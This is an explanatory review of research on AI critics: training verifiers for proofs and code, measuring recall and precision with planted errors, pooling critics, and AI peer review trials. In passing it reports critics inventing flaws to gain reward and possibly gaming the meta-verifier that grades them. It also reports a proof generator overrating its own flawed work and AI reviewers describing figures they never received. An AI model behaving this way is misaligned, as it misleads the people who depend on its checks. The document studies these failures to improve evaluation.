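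To discourage the critic from inventing flaws, experts graded a set of critiques on whether the flaws they reported were real and justified the score. The researchers trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, to predict these grades. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing flaws earned little or no reward even when the score was right. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. Some of the rise in grades may reflect the critic learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier grades highly rather than more accurate ones, since the meta-verifier supplied the grades in both training and testing.

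The second model also helped to label new proofs, as follows:

1. The critic writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the second model checks several times whether the flaw is real, and a majority decides.
3. If enough confirmed critiques give the proof its lowest score, it gets that score. If none of the critiques reports a real flaw, it gets a 1.
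4. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this method replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. But if every critique misses an error, the flawed proof gets a score of 1, and the next version of the critic learns to accept it.

Shao and colleagues then rewarded a proof generator for proofs that the critic scored highly. With many attempts per problem, the generator earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition where the best human score was 90. Before they also trained the generator to judge its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Someone who wants an AI to check its own answer should therefore at least ask for the check separately.

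False reasons are also a problem outside mathematics. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the better of two sets of ads for a product called Tips, given a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller o3-mini both chose correctly. The larger model noticed that the losing ads were too long and never named the product, while o3-mini praised the winning ads' emoji and the heading that announced they were under 100 characters. When the researchers rewarded a judging model only if both its verdict and its reasons matched those of human experts, it gave 37% of the experts' reasons, up from 25%. One drawback is that the model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the experts missed.

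### How researchers train critics in 2026

By 2026, researchers were combining these methods. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how to do this, for a critic trained to check university-level proofs. The researchers chose AI-written proofs on which repeated runs of an existing critic disagreed, and had experts mark the errors already in them rather than planting new ones. The experts read each proof to the end, because the first slip is often trivial and the fatal error comes later. They marked both kinds and suggested corrections, producing about 2,000 marked proofs.

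The researchers then tested each part of the recipe on 94 proofs they had kept out of training. The balanced score in the table is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is low if either of them is low.

| Version of the critic | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training as a critic | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
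| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| The same, with more expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| The same, with added valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| The same, reading each proof eight times | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with no training as a critic | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Most of the training choices reduce one kind of mistake but increase another. The extra expert-marked proofs were hard cases, and most were flawed, so the critic learned to reject too much. To correct this, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. They then added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models judged valid, which produced the largest single improvement.

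In the last version, the critic reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof valid every time. It accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 15% of the flawed ones. If its mistakes were independent from one reading to the next, it would have accepted only about 19% of the valid proofs and almost none of the flawed ones, so repeated readings by one model evidently share most of their mistakes. Different models share fewer mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, though Litvak did not count false alarms.

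Much work has no right answer to compare it with, so some researchers reward a critique for improving the work. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) estimates a critique's quality by generating several revisions from it and counting how many are correct. But the model revising the work may fix something the critique never mentioned. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore tests a reward that also depends on whether the critique identified a real weakness and the revision acted on it. A critic trained only to be helpful can become too harsh or too lenient. To prevent this, *Critique-RL* (2025) first trains the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, then keeps that reward while training it to give useful feedback.

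Expert time is often the largest cost, and how much a project needs depends on how experts give their opinions. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models to write short stories and plans for AI safety experiments, with stronger models playing the expert. For the plans, training a grader on the expert's full written comments led to the same improvement as direct expert scoring, with a tenth as many expert judgements. Adjusting only the grader's instructions led to about a third of that improvement. For the stories, graders trained only on the expert's numerical scores became unreliable much sooner. Experts who have already worked out what is wrong with a piece of work should therefore write it down. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns such comments into criteria that a grader can apply to work the experts have never seen.

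### When a general model is enough

General models make different mistakes as critics. On Kong and colleagues' full set of 888 proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid ones but rejected only 38% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed ones, but only 55% for reasons that matched the experts'. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about steps that mathematicians usually leave out. Newer models may do better, but these differences are a reason to test any model before relying on it as a critic.

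Training can make a small model competitive with a much larger one. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 research papers, each with one planted error. A trained model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) found 27% of the errors, while the best system built on a 397-billion-parameter model without this training found 21%. The smaller model is cheaper to run, but both missed more than 70% of the errors. Some of the errors counted as missed appeared in the trained model's notes but not in its final review.

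General models do much better on code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a reviewer built on Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before a change went into a codebase, and 64.2% of those they caught only afterwards, counting only its first five comments on each change. These figures measure recall, so they don't account for false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) found that letting an OpenAI model read the whole codebase and run code improved its reviews before any dedicated training.

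For someone reviewing a few papers or programs who can check each report, a general model is usually the sensible place to start. Good instructions can deal with some of the failures described above. The user can ask the critic to:

- quote the exact passage it objects to
- give a case in which the step fails, or say what argument is missing
- check the step by a different method from the author's
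- say whether the conclusion survives the error
- ignore omissions that are normal in the field.

Training is more likely to be worthwhile when the critic will review thousands of items, or when its verdicts will train another model. In the second case nobody may read the individual critiques, so flaws the critic invented can go straight into the next model's training.

### One model to report and another to filter

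Dividing the work is a simple way to get more from general models. One model reports every possible error, including doubtful ones. A second model receives each report separately, along with the work itself, and decides whether the error is real. A person then reads the reports that the second model accepts. Shao and colleagues used the same division in training. It works in both cases because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

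Suppose a paper contains ten errors. The first model makes 40 reports, of which eight are correct, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 20%. The second model keeps seven of the eight correct reports and eight of the 32 false alarms. The person then has 15 reports to read instead of 40, and nearly half are correct. Recall has fallen to 70%, and the two errors the first model missed are still unreported.

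The second model should start without the first one's conversation. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), an AI system for open mathematical problems, a critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted versions of an incomplete solution seven times, while a critic without that memory rejected every one. Having the two models argue at length may add little. In debates about code and logic, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that most of the benefit to the judge came from the critic's first message.

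The filter also needs information about what counts as an error where people will use the work. *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) had AI agents sort bug reports from company software into real bugs and false alarms. Even with guidance written by people, only 25% to 29% of the reports the agents kept were real bugs. Many of the decisions depended on business rules and the conventions of a particular project. For example, the agents might have needed someone to explain that a shop's software records refunds as negative prices.

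When a second model filters the reports, nobody sees the correct ones it discards. The person running the pipeline should therefore also read a random sample of the discarded reports, and loosen the filter if any of them describe real errors.

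## Measuring how well a critic finds errors

A fluent critique gives little idea of how many errors the critic missed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) put known errors into astrophysics papers and asked three leading models to write a referee report on each. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two smaller models, trained by other researchers to review machine-learning papers, found less than 3%, even in papers from that field. Anyone who plans to rely on a critic should therefore test it first. There are three main ways to do this, and each is incomplete.

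| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plant errors and see which ones the critic finds | Recall on the planted errors | Whether the critic's other reports are right, and whether real errors are harder to find |
| Have experts check the critic's reports | Precision | Errors the critic didn't report |
| Use papers that their authors later corrected or withdrew | Recall on real errors that someone eventually noticed | Errors that nobody has noticed yet |

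### Planting errors

Researchers planted errors to test human referees before AI reviewing existed. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes one experiment in which referees found an average of three out of nine errors planted in reports of clinical trials.

It is hard to plant errors that are neither obvious nor debatable. Litvak's first set for psychology papers was so easy that general models quickly reached the maximum score. For the final set, Litvak listed 62 kinds of error, from statistical slips to unsupported claims about causes, and put ten errors into each of ten papers. Litvak made some of the harder errors by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

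Some planted errors turn out not to be errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had one model propose errors for 74 papers in eight fields and another filter out the harmless ones. When the researchers checked 40 of the remaining errors by hand, they judged 33 to be real, five debatable and two not errors at all. A critic that correctly ignored those two would score at most 95% on the 40. The researchers also warn that models may plant the kinds of error that models find easily, which would make every critic look better than it is.

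Recall also depends on which errors the test includes. The best system Nguyen and colleagues tested found 71.6% of the planted errors overall. It found 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis, but only 47% of the small changes to formulas and numbers. If four fifths of the errors had been small changes and the rest experimental errors, it would have found 55%. Zubeldia and colleagues also varied how serious the errors were, from subtle ones, such as a flipped sign on a minor term, to blatant ones, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The three best systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

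A test can also show whether a critic uses the tools it has. Some of the errors planted by Zubeldia and colleagues misreported what a cited paper had found. Skepthical, their own reviewing system, has to fetch and read the cited papers, and it found 47% of these errors in astrophysics. No other system found more than 27%, including Claude Code, an AI agent that could have looked up the papers but never did. In machine learning, fetching the papers gave no clear advantage, probably because the models had learned more of that field's literature in training.

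### Errors of omission

Every system Litvak tested missed the same seven of the 100 errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and also the details of their preregistration, a plan filed before a study begins. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A careful referee would ask about the missing information.

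An omission is hard to find because every sentence left in the paper may be correct. The critic has to work out what should be there, and asking it to quote the passage it objects to does not help because there is no such passage. Litvak cites an earlier test in which models were bad at identifying what had been removed from a document even when they saw both the original and the edited version.

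It may help to give the critic a list of what that type of paper should contain and have it quote the passage where each item appears. Medical researchers use such a list, CONSORT, for clinical trials. A person can then check the items for which the critic found nothing. This approach needs its own test, in which someone deletes a few of the listed items from a paper.

### Checking the reports

Papers also contain mistakes that nobody planted, so someone has to judge the reports that don't match a planted mistake. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues did this by hand in *To Err Is Human* (2025). Their critic used GPT-5 once to report objective mistakes, such as faulty derivations and wrong calculations, and again to remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 papers published at two leading AI conferences (NeurIPS and ICLR) and in a journal. They then divided 60 of the papers among themselves and checked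 all 316 reports on those papers. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83%.

The people who checked the critic's reports had also built the critic, and they read its reasoning before judging whether the reports were correct. A plausible false report can persuade an expert who is short of time. Someone running a similar check could mix in a few reports they know to be false and count how many the experts accept.

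Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The critic had marked 76 of the 263 as potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader. The human checkers marked 86, including 62 of the critic's 76. A user who read only the reports that the critic marked as substantive would have missed 24 of the 86 that the checkers marked.

Precision can vary greatly between kinds of report. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their critics on unaltered copies of the papers, and used models and automatic calculations to judge the reports. Across the leading systems, 3% of reports about general issues were clearly false, compared with 30% of reports about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Most systems had an overall rate below 10%, partly because the researchers did not count debatable reports as false.

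Counting false alarms per paper is also useful, because precision can fall even when the critic makes fewer of them. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 longer instructions, its false alarms on 15 machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9. But its total reports fell more steeply, from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%. With the longer instructions, GPT-5.5 also found 81% of the planted errors in that field, up from 64%. How much a false alarm matters depends on what the reader has to do about it.

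Votes from users are a poor substitute for expert checking. Nguyen and colleagues put a review system online and showed its users 27,587 comments. Users liked 407 and disliked 283. False alarms were the most common reason for a dislike. But these votes cover only 2.5% of the comments, and those may not be typical.

### Critics that object to almost everything

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) includes a side experiment in which three freely downloadable models were asked whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their research methods. The instructions told the models to leave out anything they were unsure about. Counting only usable answers, Google's Gemma 3 reported clear errors in 99% of articles, OpenAI's GPT-OSS in 89% and DeepSeek R1 in 80%. Thelwall looked at claims about 30 articles and found that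 some were wrong and others trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex to settle.

A critic that reports errors in nearly every paper may be right. The critic Bianchi and colleagues built also reported a mistake in 99% of papers, and the people who checked a sample confirmed most of its reports. But when a critic flags almost every paper, the flag alone carries almost no information. If someone planted an error in each of 100 papers and asked Gemma 3 only whether each paper contained one, it would probably flag about 99 of them, wherever the errors were. A test should therefore count an error as found only if the critic identifies where it is and what is wrong.

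Overall verdicts have the same weakness. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models each review 200 articles from 20 leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reviews. One model did this for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. Hamroun then planted one flaw in the methods or statistics of each article. The models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws.

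A sound article can often be improved, so a recommendation to revise it is not exactly a false alarm. But a model that recommends revision every time can't help an editor choose between articles. Leniency doesn't show that a model reviews well either. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers inflated papers' scores, failed to detect errors and described figures they hadn't received.

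### Estimating how many errors remain

A critic's recall is the share of errors it finds, and can be used to estimate how many it missed. To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues took five papers that team members had co-written, made three copies of each, and planted six errors in every copy. Over three runs, the critic found an average of 60% of the 90 errors.

The 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 papers average 4.4 per paper. If the critic also finds 60% of real errors, the papers contain about 263 ÷ 0.6 = 438 errors, or 7.3 each. The critic would then have missed almost three errors per paper on average.

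This estimate depends on the assumption that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the critic finds 40% of real errors, there are about 11 per paper, and if it finds 80%, there are 5.5. Real errors may well be harder to find, because the authors and referees have already missed them. The planted errors also include only mistakes that the people planting them thought of.

Litvak suggests making this kind of estimate separately for each type of error. If a critic finds only a tenth of one type, there are probably ten times as many as it reported. This would hardly change Bianchi and colleagues' total, because recall was fairly similar for all four of their error types, from 54% for mistaken cross-references to 67% for mathematical mistakes. The method doesn't work for a type of error the critic never finds, because it would require dividing by zero.

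The choice of papers also affects the estimate. Bianchi and colleagues drew the 60 papers from those in which the critic had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake. Only 24% to 36% of papers qualified, depending on where they had appeared. The critic reported an average of 5.3 mistakes per chosen paper, compared with 4.66 across all 2,500. For an average paper, the same calculation gives 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.5 errors. This assumes that the critic was equally precise on papers where it had reported only minor mistakes, which the researchers did not check.

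Comparisons over time need similar care. The average number of mistakes reported per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The rise remained when the researchers looked only at the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices do not fully explain it. But they did not measure the critic's precision and recall separately for each year, so part of the rise could come from the critic finding errors more easily in recent papers.

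### Papers that their authors later corrected

Testing a critic on real errors avoids the question of whether planted ones are realistic. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of papers with errors that the authors had acknowledged or a retraction notice had confirmed. The best model in the original tests found 21.1% of them. A year later, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), a newer model found more than half of 29 errors from the set with a single request. The comparison is inexact because the 29 errors were all in equations or proofs, while many of the errors in the full set are in figures, such as duplicated images.

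The list of known errors is also incomplete. A retraction notice may describe the fatal error and leave out smaller ones, so a critic that correctly reports a smaller one appears to have raised a false alarm. This method measures precision poorly unless experts also check the reports that match nothing on the list, as *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* recommends.

It can also be hard to decide whether the critic found the listed error. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the example of a notice that mentions only "a flaw in Lemma 9". A critic reported a problem with Lemma 9, but the model comparing the two did not count this as an exact match. The paper therefore also counts reports that raise a similar concern. This standard is fairer, but it can credit a critic that points to the right lemma for the wrong reason, so it is best to give both figures.

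The model may also have read about the correction in its training data. Thelwall's main experiment tested the same three models on 161 widely discussed retracted articles. The models recognised only 12% to 18% of them as retracted, so this may be a small problem for models like these. A model that can search the web could look up the notice. It is safer to block web searches and to use papers corrected after the model's training data ends.

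The errors in corrected papers also tend to be serious ones that people were able to find. If experts in a field rarely check the code behind a result, few corrections will mention errors in code. A critic could then do well on the test and still miss most coding errors.

### Pooling several critics

Two critics that miss different errors can together find more than either does alone. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors and Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, found 57. If their misses were independent, the chance that both missed an error would be 0.29 × 0.43, or 12.5%, and together they would find 87.5%.

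The published results show that critics tend to miss the same errors. If their misses were independent, the 11 systems in Litvak's results would together have found practically every error, but all 11 missed the same seven. Some of the 11 were the same model with different settings, so shared misses could be expected. But Nguyen and colleagues pooled six different models and got a joint recall of 83%, while the models' individual recalls would imply 99% if their misses were independent.

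Critics can miss the same errors even if they share no training data, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. Suppose half of the errors are easy, so that each critic has a 90% chance of finding them, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. Each critic then has a recall of 65%. If the critics' misses were independent across all errors, two critics would together find 88% of them. If the misses are independent only within each group, the two critics find 99% of the easy errors and 64% of the hard ones, or 81.5% overall.

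Pooling is still worthwhile. In Litvak's test it found 22 more errors than the best single system, and Nguyen and colleagues gained 12 percentage points over their best model. But the second critic should be a different model, because when Litvak ran the same models three times, the repeats found no additional errors.

Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 cost 30 cents. Refine.ink added more to what GPT-5.5 found than any other system did. Because no combination of systems found more than 93 errors, it added at most 22, at $23 or more each. That might be worth paying for a paper that will guide medical treatment, but the general models together found 91 errors without either of the two commercial tools tested. The nine general-model runs with published prices cost about $2 per paper in total.

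An extra critic also means more to read. On the ten papers, GPT-5.5 made 512 reports and Refine.ink made 305, a combined average of about 82 per paper before removing duplicates. Nobody has checked how many of these were correct, so it is unclear how much of a reader's time the extra errors would take.

The overlap between the errors two critics find helps estimate how many both missed. Suppose experts confirm 12 errors reported by one critic and 10 reported by another, with 6 errors in common. The first critic found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a recall of 60% and a total of 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 errors. Together the critics found 16, so about 4 are left. The number left is probably higher, because critics tend to miss the same errors.

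### A minimal test

The following test takes a few days of expert time, and much less for short documents:

1. Choose ten finished pieces of work like those the critic will review. They should be recent enough that the model's training data does not include them. Keep an unaltered copy of each.
2. Have someone who knows the field plant about six errors in another copy of each piece. Include subtle and serious errors of several types, and make at least ten of the 60 omissions.
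3. Have a second expert confirm that each planted error really is one. Write down where it is and what a critic must say to get credit for finding it.
4. Run the critic on both sets of copies, with the same instructions and tools it will have in normal use. Don't tell it that anyone has planted errors.
5. Count an error as found only if the critic's final report identifies it and explains it correctly. Work out recall for each type as well as overall.
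6. Take a random sample of the critic's reports on the unaltered copies. Have an expert mark each as real and important, real but minor, debatable or false, with a few deliberately false reports mixed in.
7. If corrected papers are available in the same field, try the critic on a few of them. If it does much worse than on the planted errors, those were probably too easy.

Suppose the critic finds 36 of the 60 planted errors. Its measured recall is 60%, but allowing only for chance, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 71%. The range is wider if some papers are much harder than others, and recall for a single type of error is even less certain. On the unaltered copies, the critic makes 80 reports. The expert checks 40 of them and confirms 16, so precision is about 40%. The critic will make eight reports on a typical paper, and about three will be real errors.

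Someone with only an afternoon could plant 20 errors in two of their own papers. If the critic found 12 of them, its true recall might be between 39% and 78%. That range is too wide to tell two good critics apart, but the test is enough to rule out one like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 12% of the errors in astrophysics papers when given only a one-sentence prompt.

The test is worth repeating whenever the model or its instructions change. Most of the models in these studies already have successors, and changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence prompt with detailed instructions, Claude Code's recall on the astrophysics papers rose from 29% to 61%, with the same model and tools. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran programs to check the calculations instead of only reading each paper and replying.

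## Reviewing research papers and proofs

Authors can run an AI critic on a draft before they submit it, journals and conferences can attach an AI review to each submission, and referees can consult a critic while writing their reports. This is easiest for authors, because they are free to share their own manuscript and know it well enough to recognise most false alarms. Referees read other people's unpublished work in confidence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI conferences generally allow referees some limited help from AI, while medical journals more often forbid it.

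Tests with planted errors measure how many mistakes a critic finds, but authors also want to know if a different analysis would be more convincing, or if the main result is hard to find in the introduction. Several studies have therefore compared full AI reviews with full human ones.

### Claude against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most favourable result for AI so far. Its human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service at the Harvard institute that King directs, which gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers from other universities. The service pays the reviewers well and asks them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half to help the author improve it. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review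 as high or very high.

King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers and 134 human reviews (ten papers had two). Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the first, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the second, it had a prompt written for an AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

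OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews, so that no model was assessing work by another model from the same company. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes how this worked:

1. GPT-5.5 decided which of seven areas, such as methods, framing, and figures and tables, applied to the paper.
2. It compared the human review with the AI review, both overall and within each of those areas. For the overall comparison it saw only the two reviews.
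3. It repeated each comparison with the reviews in the opposite order. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

The AI review won in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. (One of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a discrepancy pointed out in EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).) The AI reviews also won at least 87% of the comparisons in every area of King and Worthington's study. When GPT-5.5 also received the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs and never preferred the human review in both orders.

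Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%, so the editors clearly preferred the AI reviews, but less overwhelmingly than GPT-5.5 did.

The AI reviews also made false claims less often. In an audit of the reviews Claude wrote without tools, a claim was judged incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. A claim counted as incorrect only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, for example if a reviewer said the sample size was missing when it was on page 8. Claims that couldn't be settled from the manuscript stayed in the total but did not count as errors. The audit doesn't measure precision in the sense used so far,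 because a reviewer can describe a paper accurately and still object to something harmless.

### How far to trust the judges

AI models can prefer text that other AI models wrote. To test whether this explained the result, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They also ran a comparison limited to reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both tests.

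These checks make style and length unlikely explanations, but GPT-5.5 and Claude may still favor the same kinds of content in a review. The editors' judgments are the best evidence against that, though the editors had not read the manuscripts. They could tell whether a criticism was specific and well argued, but not whether it was true or whether both reviews had missed a fatal flaw.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects other objections from researchers who went through the paper's appendix. Nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, a model generated the criteria for comparing reviews, and the editors may have been judging papers outside their own fields. King and Worthington had experts look over the criteria, but did not compare them with a list that people wrote independently. Erz still believes models review papers very well, and has used them for years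 to find remaining problems before showing a paper to colleagues.

King and Worthington did not measure whether authors wrote better papers after reading the AI reviews, or test whether the reviews would help an editor decide what to accept. They say that extending the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences would take more evidence. They also did not plant errors in the papers, so the study gives no estimate of what share of errors the reviews catch. Its result supports using a strong model to comment on a draft, even for authors who could get a careful human review.

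### Why other comparisons disagree

Two smaller studies of medical journals had conflicting results. One of them, *Peer review in the age of artificial intelligence* (Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, 2026), compared ChatGPT with the human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal. The human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points. The researchers concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks critical judgement and awareness of context.

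*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal. Two editors, who did not know which reviews came from AI, rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. A review can be rated clear and useful even if it covers fewer kinds of problem.

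In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists separately assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

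This finding on incorrect criticisms conflicts with King and Worthington's audit. One possible reason is that the scientists compared against the best human reviewer, while the audit covered all the human reviews. The scientists also judged whether each criticism was right, which is a stricter test than whether the manuscript contradicts it. Their assessment took 469 hours, or nearly ten minutes per criticism. At that rate, an author would need about five hours to assess 30 criticisms.

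In the same study, an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, and another human reviewer raised 25.8%. About a quarter of the AI's points didn't resemble any that a human had made. A journal that replaced one of its human reviewers with an AI or a different human would therefore lose nearly three quarters of that person's points, though it would gain others. Adding either one as an extra reviewer would gain the new points while keeping the original ones.

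*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that AI reviews covered more of the human reviewers' concerns than a single human did, but most of this advantage disappeared after adjusting for the AI reviews' greater length. GPT, the model it examined on this point, did recover a larger share of the essential concerns than of the minor ones.

### An AI review for every paper at a conference

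The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Submissions had doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the organisers needed over 28,000 people to handle them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any reviewers. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI paid.

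The organisers did not simply ask a model for a review. Their system worked in stages:

1. Software converted the PDF to text, and the model received both versions.
2. The model looked separately for problems with the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web for earlier work when assessing significance.
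3. It combined its findings into a draft, criticised the draft for unsupported claims and mismatches with the paper, and revised it.
4. A separate automatic check looked for problems in the finished review, such as remarks that revealed who the authors were, and a person inspected the serious cases.

In a planted-error test, the full system, which works in stages, found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single request. But the final review left out some of the findings from earlier stages. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the significance errors, and the final review included only 45%. Anyone building a similar system should keep the notes from each stage so that readers can consult them.

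Afterwards, authors and committee members rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents rated them worse than human reviews for dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22), and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

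Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. But answering was optional, and only 2,009 of the 5,834 responses were about AI reviews, so these cover fewer than one in eleven of the papers. Respondents also knew which reviews came from the AI, so their general opinion of AI may have affected their ratings.

Committee members' answers suggest that the organisers were right to keep the human reviewers. Some 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Members also complained that it misread equations and tables, and that its reviews were so long that they made extra work for everyone else.

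### Searching for counterexamples in mathematics

Reviews like these mix opinions, which nobody can settle, with claims that a reader can check. In mathematics, people can instead ask only for counterexamples to the stated theorems, each of which the author can check.

MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, used this method on recent papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes the study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog about mathematics and AI. The team had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

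| Result for the paper | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The wording is wrong in some case, but the intended claim is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

A theorem that fails to exclude n = 0 would be an example of the mildest kind of problem. The rate of major errors fell by three quarters to 1.5%, but that is only two of 137 papers, compared with about eight at the earlier rate. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about 1% of the time, so the fall was probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The fall in errors with a simple repair, from 200 of 656 papers to 22 of 137, is firmer evidence that something changed.

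Gehrunger thinks authors had probably begun checking their own papers with AI and correcting the errors they found. Many colleagues have told him they do this. If the fall really was three quarters and this fully explained it, authors would have had to remove about three quarters of the major errors this way before the papers appeared. Just over a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged using AI, but an author who used it only to check a draft might not mention it.

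His other explanation is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may be worse at spotting errors in an AI's argument than in a person's. In that case, the papers could contain as many errors as before. Someone could test this by planting the same kinds of error in human-written and AI-written proofs and comparing the critic's recall on each.

Even if the fall is due to authors checking their drafts with a model, it exaggerates how much the papers improved. These authors remove the errors that such a model can find. Researchers who later search the same papers with a similar model therefore find few errors, but the errors that neither model can find remain.

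A search for counterexamples also can't detect a faulty proof of a true theorem. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) gives an example in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*. He asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check a paper he had published in 2023 with a former student, because he had long doubted a calculation in its last section. The model reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain sets incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description. The student had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier.

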